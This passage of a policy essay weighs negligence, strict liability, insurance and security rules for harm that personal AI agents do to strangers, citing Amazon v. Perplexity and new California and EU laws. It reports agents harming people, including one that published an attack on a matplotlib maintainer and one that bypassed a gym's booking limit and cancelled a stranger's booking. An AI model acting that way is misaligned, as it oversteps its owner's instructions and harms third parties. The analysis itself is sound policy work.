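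A court that counts only strangers' losses will require slightly too little care. In that example, care saves strangers $120 and the owner $40, so a precaution with the same effects would be worth taking even if it cost $140. The court would excuse the owner for skipping it, because it costs more than it saves strangers.

Under strict liability, the owner pays for the harm no matter how careful he was. The victim only has to prove that his agent caused the harm, not that he configured the agent carelessly or approved something without reading it.

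Negligence and strict liability both give owners a reason to take care, but only strict liability also discourages them from running too many agents. Under negligence, a careful owner owes nothing to the strangers her agent harms. She pays $60 for care and expects $10 in losses of her own, so she runs any agent worth more than $70 to her. Her agent still does $30 of expected harm to strangers, which brings its social cost to $100. She therefore keeps running agents worth between $70 and $100 to her, even though they cost society more than that. Strict liability makes her pay the other $30, so she stops running them. Steven Shavell set out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

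Among the 300 people in the example, a negligence rule has the same result as a rule requiring care. Both lead to 30 extra agents, at a cost of $450 a year. The difference would matter more if careful agents still did a lot of damage.

Under strict liability, however, a victim who expects full compensation has less reason to protect herself. This hardly matters for a parent who answers a treasurer's message, since she could do little anyway, but it does matter for a firm that sells booking software and leaves out a safeguard. Courts can address this by reducing compensation for careless plaintiffs.

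Product liability applies to whoever makes or sells a product, and it comes in three forms. If one item has a flaw that isn't in the design, such as a ladder with a cracked rung, the maker is strictly liable. If the design itself is dangerous, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable safer design existed, which is close to proving negligence. The maker may also be liable for failing to warn users. Herbosch expects American courts to treat AI agents as products, although those courts have sometimes treated software as a service. OpenClaw's early default, which accepted connections from any network, would be well suited to a design claim because the safer design only required a different default.

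### Tracing one harm in six

Victims can sue an agent's owner only if they can identify him. Suppose they can trace only a share *t* of the harm to the owners responsible. Under strict liability, taking care then saves an owner $40 of his own losses plus $120 × *t* in compensation. Care costs $60, so it saves him money overall only if *t* is more than one-sixth.

The table applies this to the same 300 people. Without any liability, they and the people they harm lose $6,250 a year in total.

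| Rule for owners (invented numbers) | Harm traced to its owner | Agents running | Are owners careful? | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All | 200 | Yes | $20,000 |
| Strict liability | 1 in 5 | 224 | Yes | $19,712 |
| Strict liability | 1 in 10 | 235 | No | −$4,113 |
| Negligence | All, or 1 in 5 | 230 | Yes | $19,550 |
| Negligence | 1 in 10 | 235 | No | −$4,113 |

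Tracing one harm in five achieves almost as much as tracing all of them, but tracing one in ten achieves very little. The drop is sharp because every owner is assumed to have the same costs. If owners' costs varied more, the change would be gradual, but the first improvements in tracing would still help much more than the last.

Under negligence, the threshold depends on how courts treat harm that might have happened anyway. In the example, a careless owner has a 10% yearly chance of an incident and a careful one 2%, so if a careless owner has an incident, there is an 80% chance that carelessness caused it. American courts normally require only that carelessness was more likely than not the cause, so the victim would receive her full $1,500. Taking care then saves the owner money if victims trace more than about 13% of the harm.

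Herbosch suggests borrowing the loss-of-chance rule from medical malpractice, which pays a victim her loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. Here she would get $1,200, and the threshold would return to one in six. The rule would help victims more when care is less effective. If taking care cut the chance of an incident only from 10% to 6%, carelessness would be the cause 40% of the time, and the victim would get $600 instead of the nothing she would get under the ordinary rule.

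Victims today can probably trace far less than one-sixth of the harm. The public knows about the gym booking because the owner talked to a reporter. The owner of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, came forward but stayed anonymous. The victim of a hijacking may not suspect that an agent was involved.

Courts could make up for poor tracing by multiplying damages. If victims can trace one harm in ten to an agent's owner, an award of $15,000 for a $1,500 loss would restore owners' full incentive to prevent harm. But many owners could not pay that much, and the award would be hard to justify to the owners who are caught.

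### Small losses and empty pockets

Even a victim who finds the agent's owner may have suffered a kind of loss that the law doesn't compensate. People have a general duty to take reasonable care when they might physically injure others, but Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits claims for purely financial loss and that product liability consistently excludes them. Strangers harmed by personal agents mostly lose money, time, privacy or reputation. Separate rules on defamation and privacy cover some of these losses, and the matplotlib maintainer's best claim would probably be defamation. The parents who paid a thief through the football club treasurer's agent lost only money, so they would have to argue that the treasurer owed them a special duty because she handled the club's fees.

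The sums are also often too small to justify a lawsuit. A plaintiff suing under the main federal anti-hacking law must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ten parents who lost $150 each would fall short even if they combined their losses. Public officials can act when no single victim would bother. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, but they are less likely to pursue a single hobbyist.

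An owner without money has little to fear from a judgment against him. In the example, taking care saves the owner money only if the share of harm victims trace, multiplied by the share of those losses they collect, is more than one sixth. If they trace half the harm and collect a third of what they are owed, the product is exactly one sixth, so the owner has no financial reason to prefer care.

Suing the author of free software raises a different problem. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues for holding developers liable partly because they can spread the cost through their prices. A volunteer who gives a program away can't do that. He might respond to liability by making the program safer, but he might also stop publishing it. The usual disclaimer in an open-source licence gives him limited protection, because a stranger who never used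 the program never agreed to the disclaimer.

### When a thief was in control

The owner of a hijacked agent can argue that the hijacker did the harm. But under an American doctrine called enabling torts, someone whose carelessness makes another person's wrongdoing possible can still be liable. Herbosch uses this doctrine to argue that a user's carelessness will seldom excuse an agent's developer, though he notes that some scholars criticise it. A deliberate crime by an outsider is a better excuse than a user's mistake, so the owner of a hijacked agent would have a stronger defence than a developer whose user was careless.

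A court ruling on botnets, whichever side it favoured, would settle little about agents with access to their owners' relationships. A website that sued the owner of one hijacked camera in a botnet would struggle to prove causation, because the attack would have succeeded without that camera. The parents in the football club would not have this problem, because the thief needed the treasurer's account in particular.

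### Whose act was it? Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known American lawsuit over personal agents concerns who is acting when an agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent.

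On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy things on Amazon for shoppers while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused this preliminary injunction (Weld, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*, 17 March 2026) and threw it out on 4 August.

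The appeal depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

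On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It had started blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

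The August ruling helps Perplexity, but it may expose agents' owners to lawsuits, because a site may sue the user if the user is the one who accesses it. Law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges left tort claims against Perplexity open and confirmed that Amazon can still set terms for its own users. Breaking such terms can be expensive. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn lost an anti-hacking appeal against hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn's public pages, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken the user agreement.

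A court might rule differently on Muse than on Comet. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Meta's machines contact the shop, and Ropes & Gray warn that a design like this could change the result. An OpenClaw agent on its owner's laptop is closer to Comet. If Muse and the OpenClaw agent did the same thing to the same website, a court might treat Meta as the actor in the first case and the laptop's owner in the second. That distinction may suit an anti-hacking statute, but it is an odd way to decide who should compensate a stranger, because her loss is the same wherever the software runs.

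Contracts are also poorly suited to protecting strangers. Amazon can enforce its terms against its customers, but a person whom an agent harms through a website usually has no contract with the agent's owner.

### New laws in California and Europe

Under California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defeat a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to Yao. The law therefore applies to owners as well as companies. It does not make anyone liable by itself, so the victim still has to prove the rest of her case. Yao points out that the law also leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

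The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused her damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the evidence is too technical for her to prove the defect or the causal link, a court may presume it unless the maker shows otherwise.

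But few of the harms that personal agents are known to cause would qualify. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. A European parent who paid a thief could not use it to recover her money, and someone who lost a place in a gym class could not claim under it either. A person whose family photos an agent deleted from a shared folder would have a better claim.

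The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. This exclusion probably covers OpenClaw. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw's code would still be liable for defects in that code. The exclusion protects volunteers, but the software with the fewest safeguards may have no maker whom a European victim can sue under the directive.

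### Dividing the bill between developer and owner

Herbosch thinks existing law needs adjustment rather than replacement. In his view, victims who did not choose to deal with an agent should have a claim against both its developer and its user. The developer should normally be strictly liable, because it decides how to train the agent and which safeguards to include, and is therefore the least-cost avoider. The user should be liable for negligence, and courts should expect more care from users who better understand the agent's limits.

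This combination works well in the invented example. Negligence liability makes the owner spend $60 on care. If the developer pays for the remaining $30 of harm and adds it to the price, running a careful agent costs the owner $100, which equals its social cost. Owners then make both choices correctly, and victims can claim the remaining $30 from one company rather than from thousands of individuals.

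As Herbosch acknowledges, American courts usually treat an AI's mistakes as design defects, so developers are not strictly liable for them. He proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable.

The best objection is that these changes help least with the harms personal agents cause. Product liability would still exclude purely financial losses, and users have no general duty of care beyond physical harm. Treating bad data as a defect would not help someone harmed by an agent that did its task too well. The price mechanism also has a gap, because OpenClaw and most use of Muse are free. Meta could start charging, but if it absorbed the $30 instead, owners would go back to running agents worth only $70 to them.

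Holding owners more responsible when they know the danger could also reward ignorance, because an owner who never reads the warnings would be less liable than one who does. Courts can avoid this by asking what the owner should have known.

### Who chose the means?

Yao would decide between owner and developer by examining what passed between the owner and the agent. His main evidence is the interaction log, a record of the instructions, the steps the agent took and the approvals it obtained. The court would look at the particular step that did the harm and consider four points:

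- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of recorded steps connects that goal to the harmful one;
- whether the harmful step was within the permissions the agent had;
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking, for instance by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party.

If the owner set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the owner to someone who hires an independent contractor. A householder is generally not liable for how a roofer does the job. Likewise, the owner would generally be liable only if he controlled the means or knowingly approved them. Otherwise, the company that built or supplied an agent able to take the harmful step unchecked would be liable. If no recorded chain connects the harm to the owner's goal, Yao compares the agent to an employee who abandons his work for purposes of his own. The owner would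 then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

Developers could protect themselves by meeting what Yao calls the Reasonable Agent standard. Their agents would ask for approval before high-risk steps, show how certain they are, check regularly that they are still pursuing the owner's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. An owner who knowingly turned off these requests would take on more of the blame. Under this approach, MJ Rathbun's owner would be liable to the extent that he knowingly gave the agent its freedom and ignored warning signs, and the developer might also be liable for letting the agent publish without review.

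The contractor comparison is incomplete because a householder can escape liability for a roofer's mistakes partly because the neighbour can sue the roofer, whereas nobody can collect damages from an agent. If the developer is a volunteer, excusing the owner may leave the victim with nothing. The rule could also encourage vague instructions, since owners could avoid liability by asking only for a result and never looking at how the agent achieves it.

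The logs may also be hard to get. Yao recognises that a developer facing a claim may control the evidence, and would let courts hold missing or poor records against the developer. With OpenClaw, however, the records may be on the owner's laptop, and the owner can delete them before the victim learns his name. Yao's test is most useful for services like Muse and dots, where a company could keep complete records and build in the approvals.

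### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability avoids most of this inquiry. Yao cites the law professor David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable rule because advanced AI so badly upsets the usual assumptions about who acts for whom. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that American courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

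Usefulness to strangers is also the best economic argument against strict liability, because an owner would pay for all the harm his agent does and receive nothing for the good. Suppose again that each agent does $40 of good for strangers a year, so that a careful one has to be worth only $60 to its owner for the group to benefit. Strict liability would stop agents worth less than $100, while negligence would stop only agents worth less than $70. Compared with the ideal outcome, strict liability would cost the group $800 a year and negligence $50. Negligence does better whenever the good exceeds $15 per agent. Most personal agents may well do less good than that, but nobody has measured it.

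A no-fault fund would pay victims from a common pool without first identifying whose agent was responsible. Victims would be compensated even when the agent can't be traced or its owner can't pay. Yao accepts that such a fund could fill gaps his own approach leaves. Herbosch sees a case for having society bear part of the cost when AI benefits people who don't pay for it.

A fund can weaken owners' reasons to take care. If every owner contributed $150 a year regardless of behaviour, the fund would have the same effect as the flat charge, which left everyone careless. Charging careful owners less would help, but someone would have to check who is careful, as with compulsory insurance. A fund would also need a way to reject false claims. If victims don't have to identify the agent that harmed them, almost any victim of online fraud could blame one.

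### Who should pay for the gym class?

The gym is in Melbourne, so the Californian and European laws do not apply, but Australian courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk of harm. The supplier of the booking software was the most clearly careless by that test, because adding the missing authorisation check would have taken it very little work.

Andrew, the agent's owner, may have been careless as well. He could have told the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking. Herbosch points out that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. The agent had already found a way past the gym's limit on advance bookings, which gave Andrew more reason than any notice in a manual to expect that it would bypass other limits.

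Under Yao's test, the cancellation was a means to Andrew's goal, since removing the person in first place directly moved him up. Andrew had not chosen it, so much of the responsibility would pass to whoever supplied an agent that could cancel a stranger's booking without asking. A claim against Anthropic, whose model the agent used, would depend on whether a safer design was available. Peter Steinberger has said that the latest models usually refuse such requests, which suggests that a safer design is possible, but a court might ask whether it was possible when Anthropic released the model Andrew used.

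Strict liability gives the simplest answer. Andrew says his agent cancelled the stranger's booking, so he would pay for the class. This seems fair because he wanted the place and the stranger had done nothing wrong. But no sensible person would sue over one class under any rule.

The displaced member's easiest remedy is to complain to the gym. The gym can offer her another class at little cost, then seek reimbursement from its software supplier or from Andrew under their contracts. This would compensate her without a lawsuit, although one class costs too little to give anyone much reason to be more careful next time. This remedy works only because a business deals with both members. The matplotlib maintainer had no such business to turn to when an anonymous owner's agent attacked him on its own blog.

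## Can insurance price the risk?

An owner who is liable for the harm his agent does can buy insurance to cover it. The insurer has to estimate that harm in advance and charge him for it, so an accurate premium would have the same effect as a corrective charge without a government having to set one. This is true only of liability insurance, which pays other people's claims against the policyholder. Insurance against the owner's own losses, such as a drained bank account, pays strangers nothing and may make them less safe, because an owner who is covered has less reason to secure his agent.

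Insurers also charge only for what their customers legally owe. In the invented example of owners' choices, a careless agent is expected to do $150 of harm to strangers each year, and a careful one $30. If victims can trace and recover only a tenth of that, the insurer expects to pay $15 a year for the careless agent and $3 for the careful one. Being careful then lowers the premium by $12, although it reduces the expected harm by $120.

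Victims can insure themselves too. A parent who paid a thief through the football club treasurer's agent might recover the money from her own policy, but then her premium pays for the treasurer's carelessness. Her insurer could take over her right to sue the treasurer, and a company with hundreds of similar claims has more reason to sue than someone who lost $150.

### Premiums that reward care

If victims could trace every harm and insurers could see how owners behaved, an insurer would charge careless owners $150 and careful ones $30, plus its running costs. Owners would then take care. The insurer could also refuse to cover anyone with an open control panel, or reject claims from owners who had turned off approval requests. It could scan for open panels, as SecurityScorecard did, but it couldn't see whether owners read the requests they approve.

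If the premium is the same for everyone, insurance creates moral hazard: insured people take less care because someone else will pay. Care saves the owner only $40 of his own losses, less than the $60 it costs. Insurers limit this problem with a deductible, the part of each claim that the owner pays. In the example, care lowers the yearly chance of an incident by eight percentage points, so every $100 of deductible makes care worth another $8 to him. A deductible of just over $250 is enough to make him careful, and the insurer still pays most of each $1,500 claim. If a second policy covers his own losses, the deductible has to be more than $750.

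A single premium also leads to adverse selection, where riskier people buy more cover. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and half are careless. The insurer breaks even at $90, so careful customers pay $60 too much and some leave. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the premium climbs towards $150. Owners without savings may not buy cover at any price, because they have little to lose from a court judgment.

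### Ten thousand claims at once

Insurance works best when losses average out across many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1,500 claim. If the risks are independent, it can expect about 200 claims a year, give or take 14, for a total of about $300,000. Even an unusually bad year with 242 claims would cost only $363,000.

Now suppose the claims all come from one flaw in a widely used model, and there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker exploits it. The average cost is still $300,000 a year, or $30 per policy. But in most years nobody claims, and in a bad year all 10,000 customers do, which costs $15 million. The insurer has collected only $300,000 that year and needs another $14.7 million. If investors want 10% a year for keeping that much money available, that adds $147 to the price of each policy. If the risks were independent,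 a reserve large enough for 242 claims would add 63 cents.

Selling more policies doesn't solve this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the risk that remains however many policies an insurer sells. If *q* is the yearly chance of a shared failure and *d* is how much more the insurer expects to pay per policy in a year with one, the average claim per policy has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the mean) of at least *d*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). Here that minimum is $210, for ten thousand customers or ten million. If the risks were independent, the standard deviation would be $2.10 for ten thousand customers and would keep falling as the insurer added more.

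Real portfolios would combine both kinds of risk, but the shared part could be large. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). By February, malicious skills on ClawHub had compromised more than 9,000 OpenClaw installations, the actuary James Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Those compromises came from several hundred skills rather than one flaw, and the count doesn't show whether any third parties lost money.

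Insurers can protect themselves by excluding shared failures. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, policies exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers were already discussing exclusions for events where one model or platform harms many organisations. Such exclusions keep premiums affordable, but they leave strangers without insurance money in the years when the most people are harmed.

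### What businesses can buy

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI by default because nothing in them excluded it. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

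In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the wording, which defines generative AI as any trained machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", a definition that includes the model in every personal agent.

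The insurer Berkley has an even broader exclusion for some management and professional policies. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so a firm might lose cover because of someone else's agent.

It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies (PYMNTS, *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*). The co-founder of Testudo, a firm that sells separate AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. But in July Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers had adopted them (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real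 confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Specialist insurers are filling some of the gap. Testudo designed its policy to cover other people's financial losses from AI errors, as well as defamation and leaks of protected information. These are much like the harms that personal agents do to strangers. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy for businesses that use agents. It applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated by an attacker, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Much of the policy covers the insured firm's own costs, such as misdirected payments and runaway usage bills, but it can also pay claims for discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage.

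Ordinary cyber policies may cover a hijacked agent, but they are poorly suited to overreach, because most are written for security events such as break-ins. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker", according to Claims Journal. Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. An agent that cancels a stranger's gym booking for its owner could therefore be left uncovered.

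### What households can buy

Private owners have fewer options. The liability part of a standard American homeowners' policy covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, but an agent's victims rarely suffer either. Insurers have also given this market little attention. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a chart on which insurers can mark how eleven types of policy would respond to AI losses. The list includes car and directors' liability, but not household liability.

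Most personal cyber insurance covers the household's own losses. Mercury Insurance sells an add-on for homeowners and renters that covers extortion, damaged software and online fraud against the policyholder. Chubb lists similar benefits, including replacing money stolen from the policyholder's accounts.

One policy does cover harm to others. Tokio Marine HCC's *Cyber Protection for Today's Digital Lifestyle* offers individuals "security and privacy liability" cover, which pays for legal defence, settlements and judgments if private information in their care is lost, stolen or exposed. The brochure's example is a volunteer who coaches a child's sports team. At rates valid until June 2025, the cheapest version cost $500 a year for up to $100,000 of cover, about twice the price of a $20-a-month agent subscription. Cover of up to $1 million cost $2,500 a year.

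This policy might protect the football club treasurer if a thief copied parents' private messages. It seems less likely to repay parents who sent the thief money, because its cybercrime cover is for the policyholder's own losses. If the insurer treated each parent's $150 loss as a separate claim, none would reach the $500 deductible. The policy would probably not help a stranger whom an agent harmed without any breach. It also excludes "widespread" and "operating system" events, so it may not pay after a failure that affects many owners at once.

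Insurers are willing to cover some household machines. In November Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux launched home insurance for humanoid robots in Britain, including liability cover, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). But a robot mainly endangers people and objects near it, and home insurers have long priced those risks.

### Insurers as private regulators

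*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance adds. Even without insurance, firms may take too little care because they cannot pay for the worst losses, feel pressure from competitors, expect a government bailout or are overconfident. Insurers can counter moral hazard with deductibles, premiums set for each firm, monitoring and safety conditions. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

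Insurers can improve matters most where firms were least careful to begin with. Trout therefore expects them to do little about small risks, where firms already face pressure from both the market and liability, and more about catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers. He proposes requiring the leading AI developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks only, provided by a single specialist insurer that they would ideally own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if this market grows, although it did not fund the article.

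Part of his argument is stronger for private owners. Unlike firms, they have no customers who might leave over harm they cause, so market pressure does little to make them careful, even about small risks. They may also have few assets and, as the user study of security warnings suggested, too much confidence in their ability to spot problems.

Getting insurers to act on this is difficult. An insurer that covers a few AI developers can send engineers to inspect each one. But in the invented example, making a careless owner careful is worth $100 a year to society, so an inspection that costs more than that is wasteful even if it always works. Insurers would therefore have to rely on automatic checks for most owners.

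Insurers can learn much faster from thousands of $1,500 claims than from a catastrophe that has never happened. But insurers need records that show what went wrong, and Li points out that OpenClaw leaves few records and doesn't always behave the same way twice.

### Pricing from an agent's activity records

Xu and colleagues propose setting premiums from those records. The insurer would assess a single task done for a particular customer, using the log of every step the agent took, rather than put one price on a model or product. The same action can carry very different risks depending on where the agent takes it. Deleting data from a test folder is harmless, for example, but could be ruinous if the data were a company's only customer database.

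The method has three stages. Software first sorts each step into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the step on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The first score multiplies the rest, so a step that only reads data adds no risk. Finally, the software combines these scores with the value of what the customer has at stake to estimate the expected claim:

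*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × the average amount payable

Here *p* is the chance of a loss, *v* is how strongly the records link that loss to the agent, and *ρ* is the share the customer has agreed to bear. The amount payable is the loss minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1,500 loss, *v* is 0.8, the customer bears no share and the deductible is $250. The expected claim is then 0.1 × 0.8 × $1,250, or $100. The insurer adds a margin and a surcharge for rare, very large losses.

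The system can also use the same estimate to prevent losses. It pauses the agent before a step if stopping to review that step costs less than the claims the review is expected to avoid.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, pricing by product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while pricing from activity records missed by $569. Product pricing also caused adverse selection, as low-risk customers left and the flat premium rose. But the team generated these losses with its own rules because no insurer has yet published a history of claims against agents. Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts.

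A test on 1,000 logs from real coding agents gave more useful evidence about prevention. Reviewing 18.8% of the tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51.3% of the tasks. Better pricing alone left these large losses unchanged. However, the method was only modestly good at recognising danger, scoring 0.637 on 5,000 coding logs, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

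These results don't apply to most personal agents. The method requires a defined role with fixed permissions and many similar past tasks, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended agents. An insurer might be able to price the risk of a shopping agent limited to spending $200 at approved shops, but an OpenClaw agent that reads mail, writes code and installs new skills has no comparable history of similar tasks. The method also counts only losses that the policy covers, so harm to strangers affects the price only if it is covered.

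### Has cyber insurance improved security?

Cyber insurers now broadly agree on the minimum precautions to ask of customers, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. But Trout and colleagues argue that competition for customers delayed this agreement. They think the surge in ransomware attacks and premiums in 2020 and 2021 would have been milder if insurers had insisted on these precautions earlier. Trout cites critics who accuse insurers of encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

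We can't tell from the history of these requirements how many break-ins insurance prevented, because firms might have adopted the same precautions anyway after seeing what ransomware did to others. Insurance also covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach.

Other kinds of insurance have a better record. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began pooling claims records to find out what was killing patients. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Car insurers pay for crash-safety ratings, which led manufacturers to redesign cars. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Better drugs, equipment and regulation probably explain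 part of both improvements.

Much of the gain in car safety came from changes that manufacturers made, so it did not depend on millions of drivers becoming more careful. Insurers of personal agents might achieve more by publishing safety ratings for Muse, dots and OpenClaw than by inspecting their owners.

### Compulsory cover

Most places require drivers to carry liability insurance, and lawmakers could require the same of people who run agents. Victims could then collect from an insurer even if the owner had no money. Careful owners could no longer go without insurance, although they would still overpay if everyone paid the same premium.

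The cost of running the scheme could outweigh these advantages. The table uses the 300 people from the invented example and assumes that selling and managing each policy costs $30 a year. The owner pays this on top of a premium equal to the expected claims.

| Compulsory cover (invented numbers) | Harm traced to its owner | Agents running | Are owners careful? | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
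| None, and no liability | – | 250 | No | −$6,250 |
| Premium depends on care | All | 170 | Yes | $14,450 |
| Same premium for everyone | All | 70 | No | $2,450 |
| Premium depends on care | 1 in 5 | 194 | Yes | $14,162 |
| Premium depends on care | 1 in 10 | 205 | No | −$6,663 |

If victims can trace only one harm in ten, compulsory insurance leaves everyone slightly worse off than no liability at all. Owners stay careless because premiums hardly depend on care, and most pay the $30 and keep their agents. Even with perfect tracing, the $30 reduces the yearly gain from $20,000 to $14,450. Lawmakers would therefore need to improve tracing before requiring insurance.

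Enforcement is easier for cars because they have number plates and drivers need licences. Few agents carry any equivalent. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions on sites protected by the security firm Arkose Labs carried a verified signature from July to September 2026. The signature identifies only the product that sent the request, so a website could not use it to find out who the owner was or whether he had insurance. Meta could check that every Muse user was covered, but nobody has to register to run OpenClaw on a laptop. The owners easiest to insure would be those whose supplier already supervises their agents.

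A number plate for agents would have to link each one to a real person, which could let websites or the authorities track that person across the internet. Pricing insurance from activity records is more intrusive. An agent that handles email keeps a record of messages from people who never agreed to let an insurer read them, so the scheme would create a negative externality of its own. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from model suppliers. A monthly total of an agent's activity would reveal far less than its full log, but it would measure only how much the owner uses the agent, not how carefully.

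A supplier could instead buy one policy for all its customers and include the cost in its price. This would avoid most of the $30 per owner, and the supplier could check some precautions automatically. But every Muse agent depends on Meta's systems, so the insurer would face a year like the $15 million one, not the $300,000 one, scaled up to Muse's millions of owners.

Lawmakers could also limit the insurance requirement to people who use agents to handle other people's money or confidential records, such as club treasurers and landlords. One careless owner in this group can do a lot of harm, and the club or letting agency often knows who these owners are. A football club could buy a single policy for its officers and ask the treasurer to close her control panel before renewing it. That would cover the forty parents without requiring insurance from someone whose agent only compares air fares.

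## Which minimum security rules could cover personal agents?

Lawmakers can also require precautions directly, without waiting for a victim to sue. In the invented example, requiring every owner to take precautions achieved almost as much as the ideal charge, without the need to trace harm to a particular agent. Laws on connected devices already work roughly this way, but they apply to the companies that make and sell the devices, not their users.

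### Default passwords in California and Britain

California's law on connected devices, SB 327, took effect in January 2020, a little over three years after Mirai appeared. It requires manufacturers to give each device reasonable security features suited to what the device does. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, giving every unit its own password or making the buyer choose one before first use counts as a reasonable security feature. Only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the law, so if a botnet of cameras knocks a website offline, the site's owner cannot use the law to sue the cameras' manufacturer.

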